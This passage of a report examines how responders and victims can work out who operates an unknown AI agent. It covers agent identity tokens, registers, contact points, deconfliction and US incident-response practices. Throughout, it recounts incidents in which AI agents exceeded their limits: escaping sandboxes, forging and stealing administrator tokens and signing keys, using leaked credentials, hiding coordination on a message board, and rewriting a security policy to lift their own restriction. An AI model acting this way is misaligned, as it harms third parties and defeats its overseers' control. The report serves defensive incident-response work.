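Industry is also working on agent identity. The Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in March 2026, and in September Nvidia added controls over agents' identity and authority to its software (Jadhav, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, 2026). Practice seems to lag well behind. NIST's *Back to the Future* says people commonly give agents their own passwords. In August the US government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence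 Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that identity systems cannot yet give answers as precise as people and agents expect.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses the scope problem with three linked tokens, which identify the user, identify the agent and record what the user has delegated. It also suggests translating a user's plain-language instructions into precise permissions that a person can review. In the example, "list the old passwords" might become permission to read names and dates only. This would help if the password store could enforce such a narrow permission and the developer read the translation before approving it. For long jobs, nobody can list every necessary permission in advance. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic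 AI* finds that current systems can handle simple agents, but treats delegated authority for highly autonomous ones as an open question.

### A valid agent that exceeds its remit

George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described two such cases at the RSAC security conference in March 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Both happened at companies among the fifty largest in the United States by revenue. In one, a chief executive's agent lacked the permission it needed to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction, and it passed every identity check.

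The companies are anonymous and no logs are public, so outsiders cannot check the story. Kurtz also had a commercial interest in it, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that CrowdStrike launched products for securing agents at the same conference. Still, the account is plausible, because OpenAI's responders faced the same problem on 27 June, when they knew whose agents were probing the network and let them continue.

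If the story is accurate, the identity system worked, because it recorded the change under the right agent's name. The mistake was letting an agent edit the policy that limited it. A responder would have found this case straight away by looking for agents changing their own permissions, but would have missed it by looking only for invalid identities.

A company could require a person to approve each unusual action. NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Intruders already exploit this habit by sending login requests until a tired user accepts one. Approval works better for a few rare, serious actions, such as changes to security policy.

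### An agent that uses someone else's credentials

On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. To Hugging Face, a request made with one of these credentials looked like it came from the user who had exposed the credential. Even if OpenAI had given every agent a perfect cryptographic identity, the agents would not have had to present it, because Hugging Face asked only for the user's credential.

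These were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. NIST recommends tying tokens to a private key, for example with the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard. Each request then needs a fresh signature from that key, so a token left in a public dataset is useless by itself. If Hugging Face's user tokens had worked this way, the agents probably could not have used the 14 tokens. But only the service that accepts the tokens can make this change, not the operator of the agents.

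Meunier and Major point out that most web requests are unsigned, and that an unsigned request gives a website no information about who sent it. In identification friend or foe, a missing reply likewise leaves the other party unidentified. The sender of a web request also remains unknown when the website cannot reach the address where the key should be. If an operator's key server breaks down, all of the operator's honest agents become unverifiable at once.

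### Many agents with one credential

OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same credential for Artifactory. That credential also let them write to the server, so the agents could create their message board without exploiting any flaw. A responder who traced a message to the credential would have learned that it came from a research workload, but not which one. About 1,200 agents were on the board in July, so even a complete list of its users would have left that many candidates for each message.

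Cancelling a shared credential also stops every agent that uses it, which gives responders a reason to hesitate when they should act. The Web Bot Auth draft forbids shared secrets for signing and recommends a separate key pair for each automated client.

A key cannot reliably identify one agent if agents can share their keys. OpenAI's agents posted credentials on the message board for others to use, and an agent that can read its own private key could post that too. To prevent this, a company can keep the key in a separate program or chip that signs for the agent without revealing the key. The agent could still sign requests for another agent, but investigators could then at least use the log to trace each request to a run that took part.

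### A stolen or hijacked identity

In August 2025 intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft sells for customers' websites. The tokens let Drift connect to each customer's Salesforce account, which holds the customer's sales records. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders copied large amounts of data from many companies from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

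The tokens were genuine, and every victim had approved Drift's access. The logs therefore correctly listed the credential as "Drift" even when an attacker was using it. The clues that Google published included network addresses, some belonging to the anonymity network Tor, and the names of unfamiliar software. A victim could have noticed that its chat agent had started connecting from somewhere new.

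Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion in late October 2026. The FBI blames North Korea's TraderTraitor for the theft (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element in the attack (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

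Tying each token to a private key could have stopped the Drift intruders from using stolen tokens on their own machines. It would not have helped if the Binance attackers directed the tool while it was running inside the company, because the right program would have been on the right server, signing with the right key. In the 2:40 example, a hijacked inventory agent would leave the same subject, actor and scope in the log as an uncompromised one. The responder would have to look at what the agent had read just before its behaviour changed.

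### The test on OpenAI's agents

Suppose that OpenAI had given each run of its agents its own identity from the start.

| What the agents did | What the log would have shown | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote messages on Artifactory with the shared credential | Which run wrote each message | Whether the run was allowed to |
| Got a genuine administrator token through a flaw | Which run asked for the token, if the server recorded it | Any sign in the token itself that the server should have refused |
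| Stole Artifactory's signing key and made their own tokens | Whatever name the agents put in the token | The run that made it |
| Used strangers' tokens at Hugging Face | The strangers' names | Any link to OpenAI |
| Joined an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network with a stolen key | A properly enrolled machine | Any sign that it belonged to someone else |

The administrator tokens are the most serious problem because they undermine the identity system itself. On 26 June an agent submitted a forged token, and a flaw led Artifactory to issue a real one in return. The second token's signature was valid, so checking it would not have helped. On 13 July agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign its tokens. On 19 July agents running on a different model found that key in the server's storage and made themselves administrators again. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to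 keep a hidden foothold, since they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

Once an issuer's key is stolen, every token it might have signed is in doubt, including those of honest agents. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. This was necessary, but it could not stop anyone who still had a working signing key. Responders have to replace the key, and until then they should trust the network's record of which machine sent a request more than the name in the token. Even the security records may be at risk, because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

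Individual identities would have helped most at OpenAI. If Artifactory had recorded which run asked for each outside address, somebody at OpenAI could have searched those records for Hugging Face's name after reading its notice on 16 July. The search would probably have produced a list of ExploitGym runs within minutes, four days before the two companies made the connection. The same identities would have changed almost nothing at Hugging Face, because the agents never showed them there.

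### How far better controls close the gaps

Defenders of cryptographic identity can fairly reply that OpenAI's set-up was a poor example of it. They recommend a separate identity for every run, credentials that expire quickly, and a checkpoint at the network exit that allows only traffic from identified runs to approved destinations.

Separate identities largely solve the problem of the shared credential, provided that agents have no other way to get access. After the July rebuild, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads. Three days later, agents found that Artifactory would issue them anonymous tokens valid for a year, longer than any evaluation. An operator introducing separate identities therefore also has to look for remaining sources of anonymous access.

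Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, or 163 an hour for all the agents together. At that rate, a one-hour token allows up to 163 actions and a five-minute token about 14. But a single action may be enough to keep access after the token expires, if it creates a new account or reads a longer-lasting key. Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who can renew the token. Salesloft and Salesforce had to cancel Drift's refresh tokens, which software uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't even have to request a renewal, because SPIRE renews the agent's certificate automatically.

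The Web Bot Auth draft for web signatures contains no way to revoke a key. The operator can delete a stolen key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copy of the key list. The sample key list in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, long enough for about 3,900 actions at the July rate.

The checkpoint at the network exit is the strongest of the three measures because it works regardless of which credentials the agent presents to outside systems. An agent that has found someone else's password can't use it on an outside system if its request can't leave the network. Inside its own network, a company can also block every agent that doesn't prove its identity. If this stops a legitimate agent whose certificate has expired, the result is a failed job that someone can restart.

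On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent that had already taken over the machine beneath its sandbox. The agent then bypassed the controls through Artifactory. OpenAI has since limited outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations, enforced by two independent layers that the agents' workloads are not supposed to be able to change. It is also building a tool that will let responders stop evaluations by type of agent or task.

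A shared server can still hide which run made a request. When Artifactory fetches a page for an agent, an ordinary checkpoint can identify only Artifactory. The server has to pass on the identity of the requesting run, much as a delegation record lists earlier actors, and the checkpoint has to refuse requests without one. NIST mentions a draft standard, Transaction Tokens, that would carry this information along a chain of programs. However, an agent that takes over the shared server can pass on any run identity that has passed through it.

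A further weakness is that a list of permitted websites cannot distinguish an ordinary download from an attack on the same site, and an AI developer may have good reasons to let agents download data from Hugging Face. A checkpoint that reads the requests could tell some of them apart, but OpenAI's agents encrypted many of their instructions. They also worked from a sandbox at an outside cloud provider. For that part of the campaign, the exit log would have shown a run connecting to the sandbox, and OpenAI would have needed the sandbox's own records to learn that the sandbox then connected to Hugging Face.

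## Would a register of agents lead a victim to the operator?

Hugging Face could see which users' tokens the intruder was presenting, but those users had nothing to do with the attack. In principle, a register that links agents to their operators would let a victim look up an unknown agent and call whoever runs it. Most existing and proposed registers serve other purposes, such as helping agents find each other or protecting consumers. Those purposes affect what the registers record and who can search them.

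### Inventories, directories and public registers

An inventory is an organisation's own list of its agents. A technical directory is a list that many organisations share so that their agents can find and contact one another. A public register is a list that the law requires companies or individuals to join.

| | Inventory | Technical directory | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Each agent's owner, task and access | Name, version, network address and abilities | Usually an AI system and its provider |
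| Who may look it up | The organisation's staff | Anyone using the directory | The public, or only the authorities |
| Who keeps it current | The organisation | The operator, or the agent automatically | The provider or user |
| What happens to unlisted agents | They run unnoticed unless the organisation blocks them | They run, but others cannot find them | They may be illegal, but they still run |

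The responder at 2:40 a.m. needs the inventory, which can show that run 4821 exists, what its task is and who to wake. An outside victim cannot read the inventory, so it helps the victim only after someone has contacted the right company.

Most technical directories are designed for finding an agent by name or ability, but a victim has to start from a trace in a log and find the operator. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) compares several of these directories, including the Agent Name Service, which assigns names to agents and lets others look them up by name, and the Agent Directory Service, which lets others search descriptions of what agents can do.

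*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes how an agent gets into such a directory, which the researchers tested on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform. The operator submits the agent's name, version, network address and abilities. The registry rejects the request if its check fails to show that the operator controls the agent's internet domain. Otherwise, it adds evidence of the registration to a public log. The domain check gives a victim a domain to contact, but a criminal who owns a domain can also pass it.

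A few designs record details that would make a reverse search possible. In *MAGIQ* (2026), each entry ties an agent to a user, a device, an IP address and a port. A victim allowed to search by IP address could find the user directly if the agent attacked from its registered machine.

### The case for agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID consists of a unique identifier and attributes, such as the system's past incidents, the name of the company running it, and the IDs of any agents that it started or that started it. The paper suggests that this company create the ID and send it whenever the agent contacts an outside service.

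In one example, an agent starts flooding discussion forums and other services with faulty requests. Each service could block the agent, but it could then move on to another. If the agent had an ID, all the services could report it to the company running it, which could shut it down. In another example, an agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone provider records the sub-agents' IDs, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

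Chan and colleagues note that investigators could also trace the fraudulent callers through their IP addresses, so the IDs might save time without enabling anything new. A responder would still want to save that time, but the example assumes that the telephone provider requires an ID before connecting a call. Otherwise, the fraudster would use agents without IDs.

The follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes an agent's ID from "identity binding", which links the agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. The paper uses the analogy of a car registration plate, which anyone can read but only some people may use to look up the driver. It does not settle whether IDs need a register, and notes that they are useful only if other parties recognise them.

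Later proposals do include a register. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national one for company-like legal bodies through which agents would do business. It would list each body's owners and public keys, so that a business partner could check an agent's credentials in milliseconds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a responsible legal person and to the documents that define its authority. This would be more useful to a responder than most proposals, because it would help establish what an agent was allowed to do as well as who owned it.

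*AICID* (2026) describes a small, working trial register of AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each public record names the model, its version and the human operator. This suits contributors who want credit for their work, but an agent that has strayed into somebody else's network may have no reason to give its registration number.

### What governments require

Several governments require companies to register some AI systems, but these laws were not written to help victims trace agents. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

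| Place | Measure | Status | Coverage of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers register high-risk AI systems | Law | Only agents that count as high-risk systems |
| Vietnam | Registration of high-risk AI systems | Law since 1 March 2026 | No separate category |
| China | Registration of public-facing generative AI | Law | Treated as generative AI services |
| China | Identity codes for agents | National standard, described as a guideline | Agents in general |
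| Estonia | A code for an agent acting for a person | Draft | One agent per person at first |
| United States | AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | A list of vetted providers |
| United States | Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill | Agents in government and corporate networks |

The EU's register covers systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit. It records that a system exists and who provides it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* estimates that most agents probably fall outside it. In May, negotiators agreed on amendments that, according to Digital Policy Alert, require providers to register AI systems in the EU database. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the amending package entered into force on 27 July, though it also gives companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

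Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including registration requirement enters into force* covers Vietnam's law. Forkast criticises Chinese regulators for approving agents as ordinary generative AI services without considering the particular risks of software that acts in many steps. China's newer standard is meant to create a unified identity system for all agents, according to Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The standard is a guideline, so it does not by itself require anyone to register.

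Estonia has come closest to a government register of individual agents. Its plan, announced in June, is meant to let people use an agent without handing over their entire digital identity, according to Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*. The plan is also meant to track the decisions that AI systems make, according to Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*. Under the draft, the authorities could look up whom an agent is acting for.

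The government has since narrowed the plan so that companies cannot register agents at first, which excludes the operators in nearly all the known incidents. By the October deadline, only the State Chancellery had approved the draft, and no ministry had, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that a registered agent also needs authentication and signatures as strong as those of a national ID card, because users who gave weakly protected agents broad powers could make the whole system less secure.

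In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal register of trusted agents (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026)). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 describes the draft in *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set standards and accredit independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents. Every agent would have to be linked to its human operator. Platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers would have to let users choose at least one approved provider.

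A list of trusted providers can mislead if the vetting is poor. Chan and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that TrustARC certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate. Similarly, a responder who dismissed an alert because it came from an approved provider's agent could be trusting a provider that was poorly vetted.

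The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to incidents. Its sponsors, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, want national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The bill would therefore probably do more to help organizations inventory the agents on their own networks than to help a victim find an agent's operator. It lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

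### How a list of agents could fail

Tracking friendly forces failed partly because many units had no tracker. A register of agents has the same weakness if employees start agents without telling the security team. The companies publishing figures on this mostly sell products for controlling agents, so good figures are hard to find. Gravitee, one of these companies, found that 24% of organisations could fully see which of their agents were communicating with each other, and that 7% had a named person formally accountable for agents' behaviour (Enterprise DNA).

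*When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites more vendor-sponsored surveys, compiled in a note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. They found that 43% of organisations used shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under a person's identity, and 68% could not reliably tell agents from people in the logs. The surveys used different methods, and the note was written partly with AI and had no formal review.

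None of these surveys asked directly whether an organisation could list all its agents. Evidence from outside the security industry is thinner but also suggests that organisations would struggle to do so. PYMNTS reported that the US government had no common way to identify agents across its agencies in August. Without one, it would struggle to compile a common list. OpenAI overlooked one version of its internal research model when it shut the others down in July, even though it had every reason to be thorough.

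A register becomes less complete when agents start other agents. If a registered agent starts ten unregistered ones, the register lists only one of the eleven, though its owner thinks it is complete. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each new agent's ID to its parent's, but they acknowledge that a user can avoid the link by copying text from one session into another. *How to Count AIs* raises the related problem of how an outsider can check a sub-agent's credential when only the parent is in the register. Inside a company, the simplest solution is for the system that starts agents to create each agent's entry, and not start any agent without one. This still misses any agents that those agents start on someone else's machine.

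Entries also go out of date, and agents may exist too briefly for anyone to list by hand. Jai Dargan, whose company Hydden sells identity software, told Stojan that a quarterly review will miss an agent that exists for only a minute. An agent that runs for one hour at a random time in a 90-day quarter has a 1 in 2,160 chance of running at the moment of the review.

*Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) proposes that agents automatically report their status at regular intervals (a "heartbeat") and whenever something changes. That keeps a list of running agents accurate, but responders often need to know about agents that have already stopped. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, the last action it had recovered was three days old. A directory that deleted finished runs would not have helped by then. The list needs to keep a dated history of runs, including the machines and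 credentials each one used.

The people who need a list may also be unable to reach it. A company's research team may keep a perfect inventory that the security team on call cannot open at night. If the list sits on the network under attack, the agents may take it offline or change it. A read-only copy kept elsewhere would be an easy safeguard. With Estonia's planned register, a victim would presumably have to persuade an authority to do the search.

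It is dangerous to conclude that an agent missing from the inventory belongs to someone else. Suppose a company's inventory lists 90% of its own agents and none of anyone else's. If the responder starts with a 10% probability that an unknown agent is the company's own, failing to find it in the inventory lowers that probability to about 1%. But if the company is running thousands of agents on hacking tests and the responder starts at 80%, the probability falls only to 29%, and accusing an outsider would be reckless.

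Even these figures may be too low, because an agent started without approval is less likely to be on the list and may be more likely to cause trouble.

### What Hugging Face could have looked up

A register leads a victim to the operator only if the operator has listed the agent, the entry is current, and the victim is allowed to read it. The victim also needs a clue that matches something in the entry. If each of the first three conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the register leads to the operator in 73% of the cases where the victim has such a clue.

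An agent ID had no chance of leading Hugging Face to the operator, because the agents presented only other people's tokens. Hugging Face could have required an agent ID with every request, but since it could not tell which requests came from agents, it would have had to require one from ordinary software too. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could extend IDs to all software.

Hugging Face could not have treated a missing ID as suspicious either. Arkose Labs, which sells bot protection, reported that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate gave no verified information about who the agent was or whom it represented, according to Stojan. Even if every malicious agent also gave none, the missing information would multiply the odds that an agent was malicious by only 1.02. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises organisations to limit what any visitor can do, for instance by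 asking for fresh confirmation before a serious action, because some agents will look exactly like ordinary customers.

A search by network address would also have failed to identify the operator. According to Willison, the agents staged the attack from an insecure app hosted by the cloud company Modal. If the app's owner had registered agents at that address, the search would have led Hugging Face to that owner, who was another victim.

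The compulsory registers would have been no better. The EU's rules generally exempt research and testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the work. A register of models can also lead a victim to the wrong organisation. It would have identified Anthropic when the UK AI Security Institute was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

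A victim must also know it was attacked before it would consult a register. Two of the companies that Anthropic's agents attacked had not noticed, so they would not have checked even a complete public register.

### A contact point that somebody monitors

Even without a register of agents, Hugging Face had two clues that could lead to an organisation, a network address and the name of an OpenAI server. The bodies that allocate internet addresses already publish who holds each block, usually with a contact for reporting abuse. Website owners can publish a security contact in a standard file called security.txt. An operator would have to make sure its addresses and domains lead to someone who can search the agents' records and stop a run at any hour.

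The address would have started a longer search. Hugging Face would have asked Modal about the app, and Modal or its customer would have had to check who was connecting to it. Their records might have shown an address belonging to OpenAI, or another stranger's machine. If each organisation replied within four hours, a search with three steps would take up to twelve hours. If each replied on the next working day, it would take three working days. One unanswered message could end the search.

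The server name was the more promising clue because it came from OpenAI's own network. Neither company has published the full name, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included a domain that OpenAI owns. Many organisations use Artifactory, so a name such as "artifactory-03" would not identify any of them. Companies can easily make the names of their internal machines traceable by ending them in a domain they own and publishing a contact for that domain.

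The two companies found their match on 20 July through such an exchange, but OpenAI's message of 17 July had not led to one. A contact point therefore needs staff who compare details with the caller rather than only confirming that a customer's data is safe.

NIST and its partners now recommend part of this. Their voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents include a channel for receiving incident reports and information from affected third parties. The recommendation doesn't specify how quickly anyone should read the reports, which matters because the agents reached Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday.

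A contact point does not help a victim whose only clues lead to an anonymity network or a disposable email address, and attackers could flood it with false reports. An intruder could also deliberately leave behind another company's server name, so the victim should ask that company to check its records and not treat the name as proof. A contact point is still the better investment for an organisation in Hugging Face's position, because publishing and staffing one costs far less than registering every agent, and it works even when the agent presents no identity.

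### Privacy, secrecy and cost

The main privacy objection is that a register could reveal what people do with their agents. Chan and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that the times and details of an agent's actions could identify its user even if the ID contains no name. A government could also demand the database that links IDs to users, or a thief could steal it. People who rely on anonymity, such as whistleblowers, would have particular reason to worry.

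Chan and colleagues later proposed a trusted intermediary that holds the identities and reveals them only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This protects users better than a public list, but the paperwork used in criminal investigations is often too slow for a live incident. The intermediary could instead forward an urgent message to the operator without revealing the user's name, since the operator can find the user in its own records.

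Companies will also object that a list of their agents reveals their suppliers and unreleased products. Competitors could see from the public log in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* when a company registers new agents, even if the entries were vague. A register could instead contain only a meaningless number and a contact for each agent, while the company keeps the task description private. A victim who has the number could then find the contact, but a victim without it could not search the register for whoever was running ExploitGym that week.

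A detailed list would also help attackers. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who knows which services an agent uses could plant hidden instructions in them, or pick out the agents with the most valuable access. An attacker could also imitate a listed agent so that investigators blame its operator. In an earlier paper, they therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as the only or conclusive evidence. Agents that serve the public need a published address anyway, so listing them adds little risk. The risk is much harder to justify for internal agents, which can stay in the company's inventory.

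The main difficulty for small operators is the work involved. If services began to require IDs, people who run their own agents might have to give them up or pay a larger company to run them. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. A monitored contact point is harder to automate. Staffing one around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. A large operator can send urgent messages to the responder already on call. A five-person company could name its hosting company or model provider as its emergency contact, if that company agrees and has the power to pause the agent.

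## What should happen before anyone knows whose agent it is?

Finding an unknown agent's operator can take hours or days, and the agent may keep doing harm in the meantime. Responders therefore have to make their first decisions before they know whose agent it is. Most of those decisions are the same whether the agent belongs to an intruder or to the company.

### The first hours in order

The responder who sees a process reading the company's passwords at 2:40 a.m. could take six steps.

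1. Contain the harm. The responder blocks the process's access to the password store and freezes the process.
2. Preserve the evidence. They copy the process's memory, its files and the relevant logs to storage that agents cannot reach.
3. Ask internal teams whether the activity is theirs. Each team gets the time, the server and the credential, so that it can search its run records.
4. Pause suspect runs. These are the runs that could have reached the password store, whether or not their teams think they did.
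5. Contact other affected organisations, such as the cloud provider whose keys the process read.
6. State publicly only what the company knows.

Blocking access to the password store protects the passwords no matter who runs the process. Blocking foreign network addresses helps only against an outsider. Phoning the developer and waiting for an answer makes sense only if the process is harmless.

The next table suggests who should be able to decide on each step.

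| Step | Who should decide | What it can conflict with |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | The responder on call, alone | Evidence, and secrecy towards an intruder |
| Preserve the evidence | The responder, with standing access to every team's logs | Speed, if the harm continues during the copying |
| Ask internal teams | The responder | Secrecy, if an employee is behind the activity |
| Pause suspect runs | The responder for a few hours, an executive for longer | Legitimate work |
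| Contact other organisations | The incident leader | Confidentiality of tests and customers |
| Make a public statement | A senior executive with legal advice | Legal deadlines that arrive before the facts |

### Steps that conflict

Acting quickly can warn an intruder. In 2020, CISA and its counterparts in allied countries listed common mistakes in handling intrusions. According to Security Magazine, one was mitigating affected systems too early, which lets the adversary notice and change tactics. A team facing a patient human intruder may learn more by watching for a while.

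Watching is riskier when the actor is a fast agent. CISA has now issued defensive guidance that calls for faster containment of such intrusions (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). In the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems, according to OpenAI, agents stole the credentials to the company's stored secrets 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert and took control of the underlying machine after almost four hours. Stopping the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would probably have prevented both.

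The company's own agents may also change tactics when something blocks them, as Codex did when Sophos stopped its download. Freezing the process as well as blocking it prevents this and keeps its memory intact for copying.

A hurried clean-up can destroy the evidence that identifies the operator. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had left at the outside storage service before removing them from public view. If it had just deleted them, it might have missed the credentials that connected it to Hugging Face.

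Containment can also obscure the result of pausing the company's agents to test whether the process belongs to one of them. If the responder blocks the process and pauses the agents in the same minute, nobody can tell which measure stopped the activity. If the process is still running elsewhere, its failed attempts to reach the password store may continue after the block, and the responder can then watch whether they stop when the agents are paused.

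Pausing agents unnecessarily is costly. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that cannot see the extent of an AI incident may suspend whole systems when they don't need to. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking its services and what it would lose by doing nothing. Suppose that pausing a group of agents for an hour costs $2,000 in lost work, and that another hour of harm would cost $100,000. Pausing is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing that harm. A company can do this calculation for each group of agents in advance and give the responder on call a list of the groups they may pause without asking.

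Restarting the agents should need more authority than pausing them. A mistaken pause loses some work, but a mistaken restart can let the harm resume, as happened after OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

### How security testers check whether an attack is theirs

Companies hire testers to attack them without warning their responders, so that they can see how the responders react. This creates the same problem as a stray agent, and testers have a routine for it called deconfliction. It usually works like this:

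1. Before the test, the company and the testers agree on the targets, the dates, the methods and the addresses from which the testers will work.
2. A few people at the company know about the test. The responders do not, but they know whom to contact about a serious alert.
3. When a responder reports something serious, the contact sends the testers its time, address and other traces.
4. The testers compare these with their own log and say whether the action was theirs.
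5. If it was not, the company treats it as a real attack and usually suspends the test.

The responder has to ask the contact about a specific action. A real intruder can strike during a test, and if the contact replies only that a test is under way, the responder may ignore the intruder. The responder should keep containing the activity until the answer arrives.

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) had a false alarm in August 2018 because nobody had told it about a test. The security company Lookout found a website that imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the US Democratic Party's voter database, and could have collected users' passwords. The DNC reported it to the FBI as an apparent attempt to break in. Within about a day of the news becoming public, the DNC learned that the site was a test carried out for the Michigan Democratic Party. Bob Lord, the DNC's chief security officer,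 said that neither the DNC nor its suppliers had authorised it.

The DNC's suspicion was reasonable, since Russian intelligence had broken into its systems two years earlier and an attacker's page would have looked the same as the test page. Removing the site was the right decision regardless of who had built it. A deconfliction contact at the DNC would have prevented the false alarm only if the Michigan party had told that contact about the test. Any team or supplier that can launch agents against a company's systems therefore has to register its tests with the same contact.

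Human testers generally know what they have done, but an agent's operator may not know what the agent has done, so deconfliction is less reliable for agents. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI's evaluation team on 16 July whether it was attacking the company, the team could have honestly said no, because it believed its agents had no internet access. The contact for an agent test therefore has to search the logs before answering. Even if the search finds no record, the question should stay open, because logs have gaps and agents can act through other people's machines.

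### The ten voluntary practices

Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published official advice for such incidents on 16 October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that only use such agents may apply it too. "Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI. The table lists the ten practices and how each could help a company recognise its own agent.

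| Stage | Practice | How it could help with recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Separate environments and a monitored exit make actions easier to trace |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Staff know whom to ask, and outsiders can report what they see |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Somebody starts looking |
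| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitoring | Responders can trust the records |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Responders can match an alert to a run |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | A pause can help confirm whose agent it is |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Little, since the operator usually knows by then |
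| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Victim and operator can compare clues |
| Report | 9. Notify government | An agency that receives both reports could connect them |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Other operators can search their own logs |

The advice under practice 1 covers several weaknesses that the July incidents exposed. The agencies recommend instructions that clearly identify an agent's task and its limits, which Anthropic's tests lacked. They also advise operators to restrict agents to intended communication channels, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and map the ways agents could keep their access or communicate undetected. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit faulty settings frequently, according to the agencies. OpenAI had assumed that its package server was a safe exception to the ban on internet access.

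The agencies favour single-use infrastructure, which an operator discards after a run, so that agents cannot leave messages there for later runs. But discarding it also destroys evidence that practice 5 requires the operator to keep, unless the operator copies the logs elsewhere during the run.

Practice 2 includes drills and criteria for judging how serious an incident is. It also covers near-misses, in which an agent presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not cause one. A company that records near-misses can learn how often its own agents stray, and use that figure as the starting probability when judging whether an unknown process is one of them. The agencies leave a common severity scale for future work, so each company has to set its own thresholds.

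The agencies also want executives more involved in pausing and restarting projects, and they warn against relying solely on AI systems to restrain other AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Executives should decide on restarts, but an emergency pause at 2:40 a.m. should not require their approval, because the agents would keep working until somebody woke an executive.

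### The objection that the practices neglect victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The list supports much of this objection. Most of the practices concern the operator's own systems, staff and records. Coordinating with affected parties comes eighth, after the operator has found the incident, collected the evidence and made its systems safe to restart. The practices are also voluntary, so a victim cannot force an operator to follow them.

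A victim such as Hugging Face needs different advice, because it has to decide what to preserve for an operator it has not yet found, which details to publish so that the operator can recognise its own agents, and what to ask for once they are in contact. A channel for outside reports helps only after the victim knows which company to contact.

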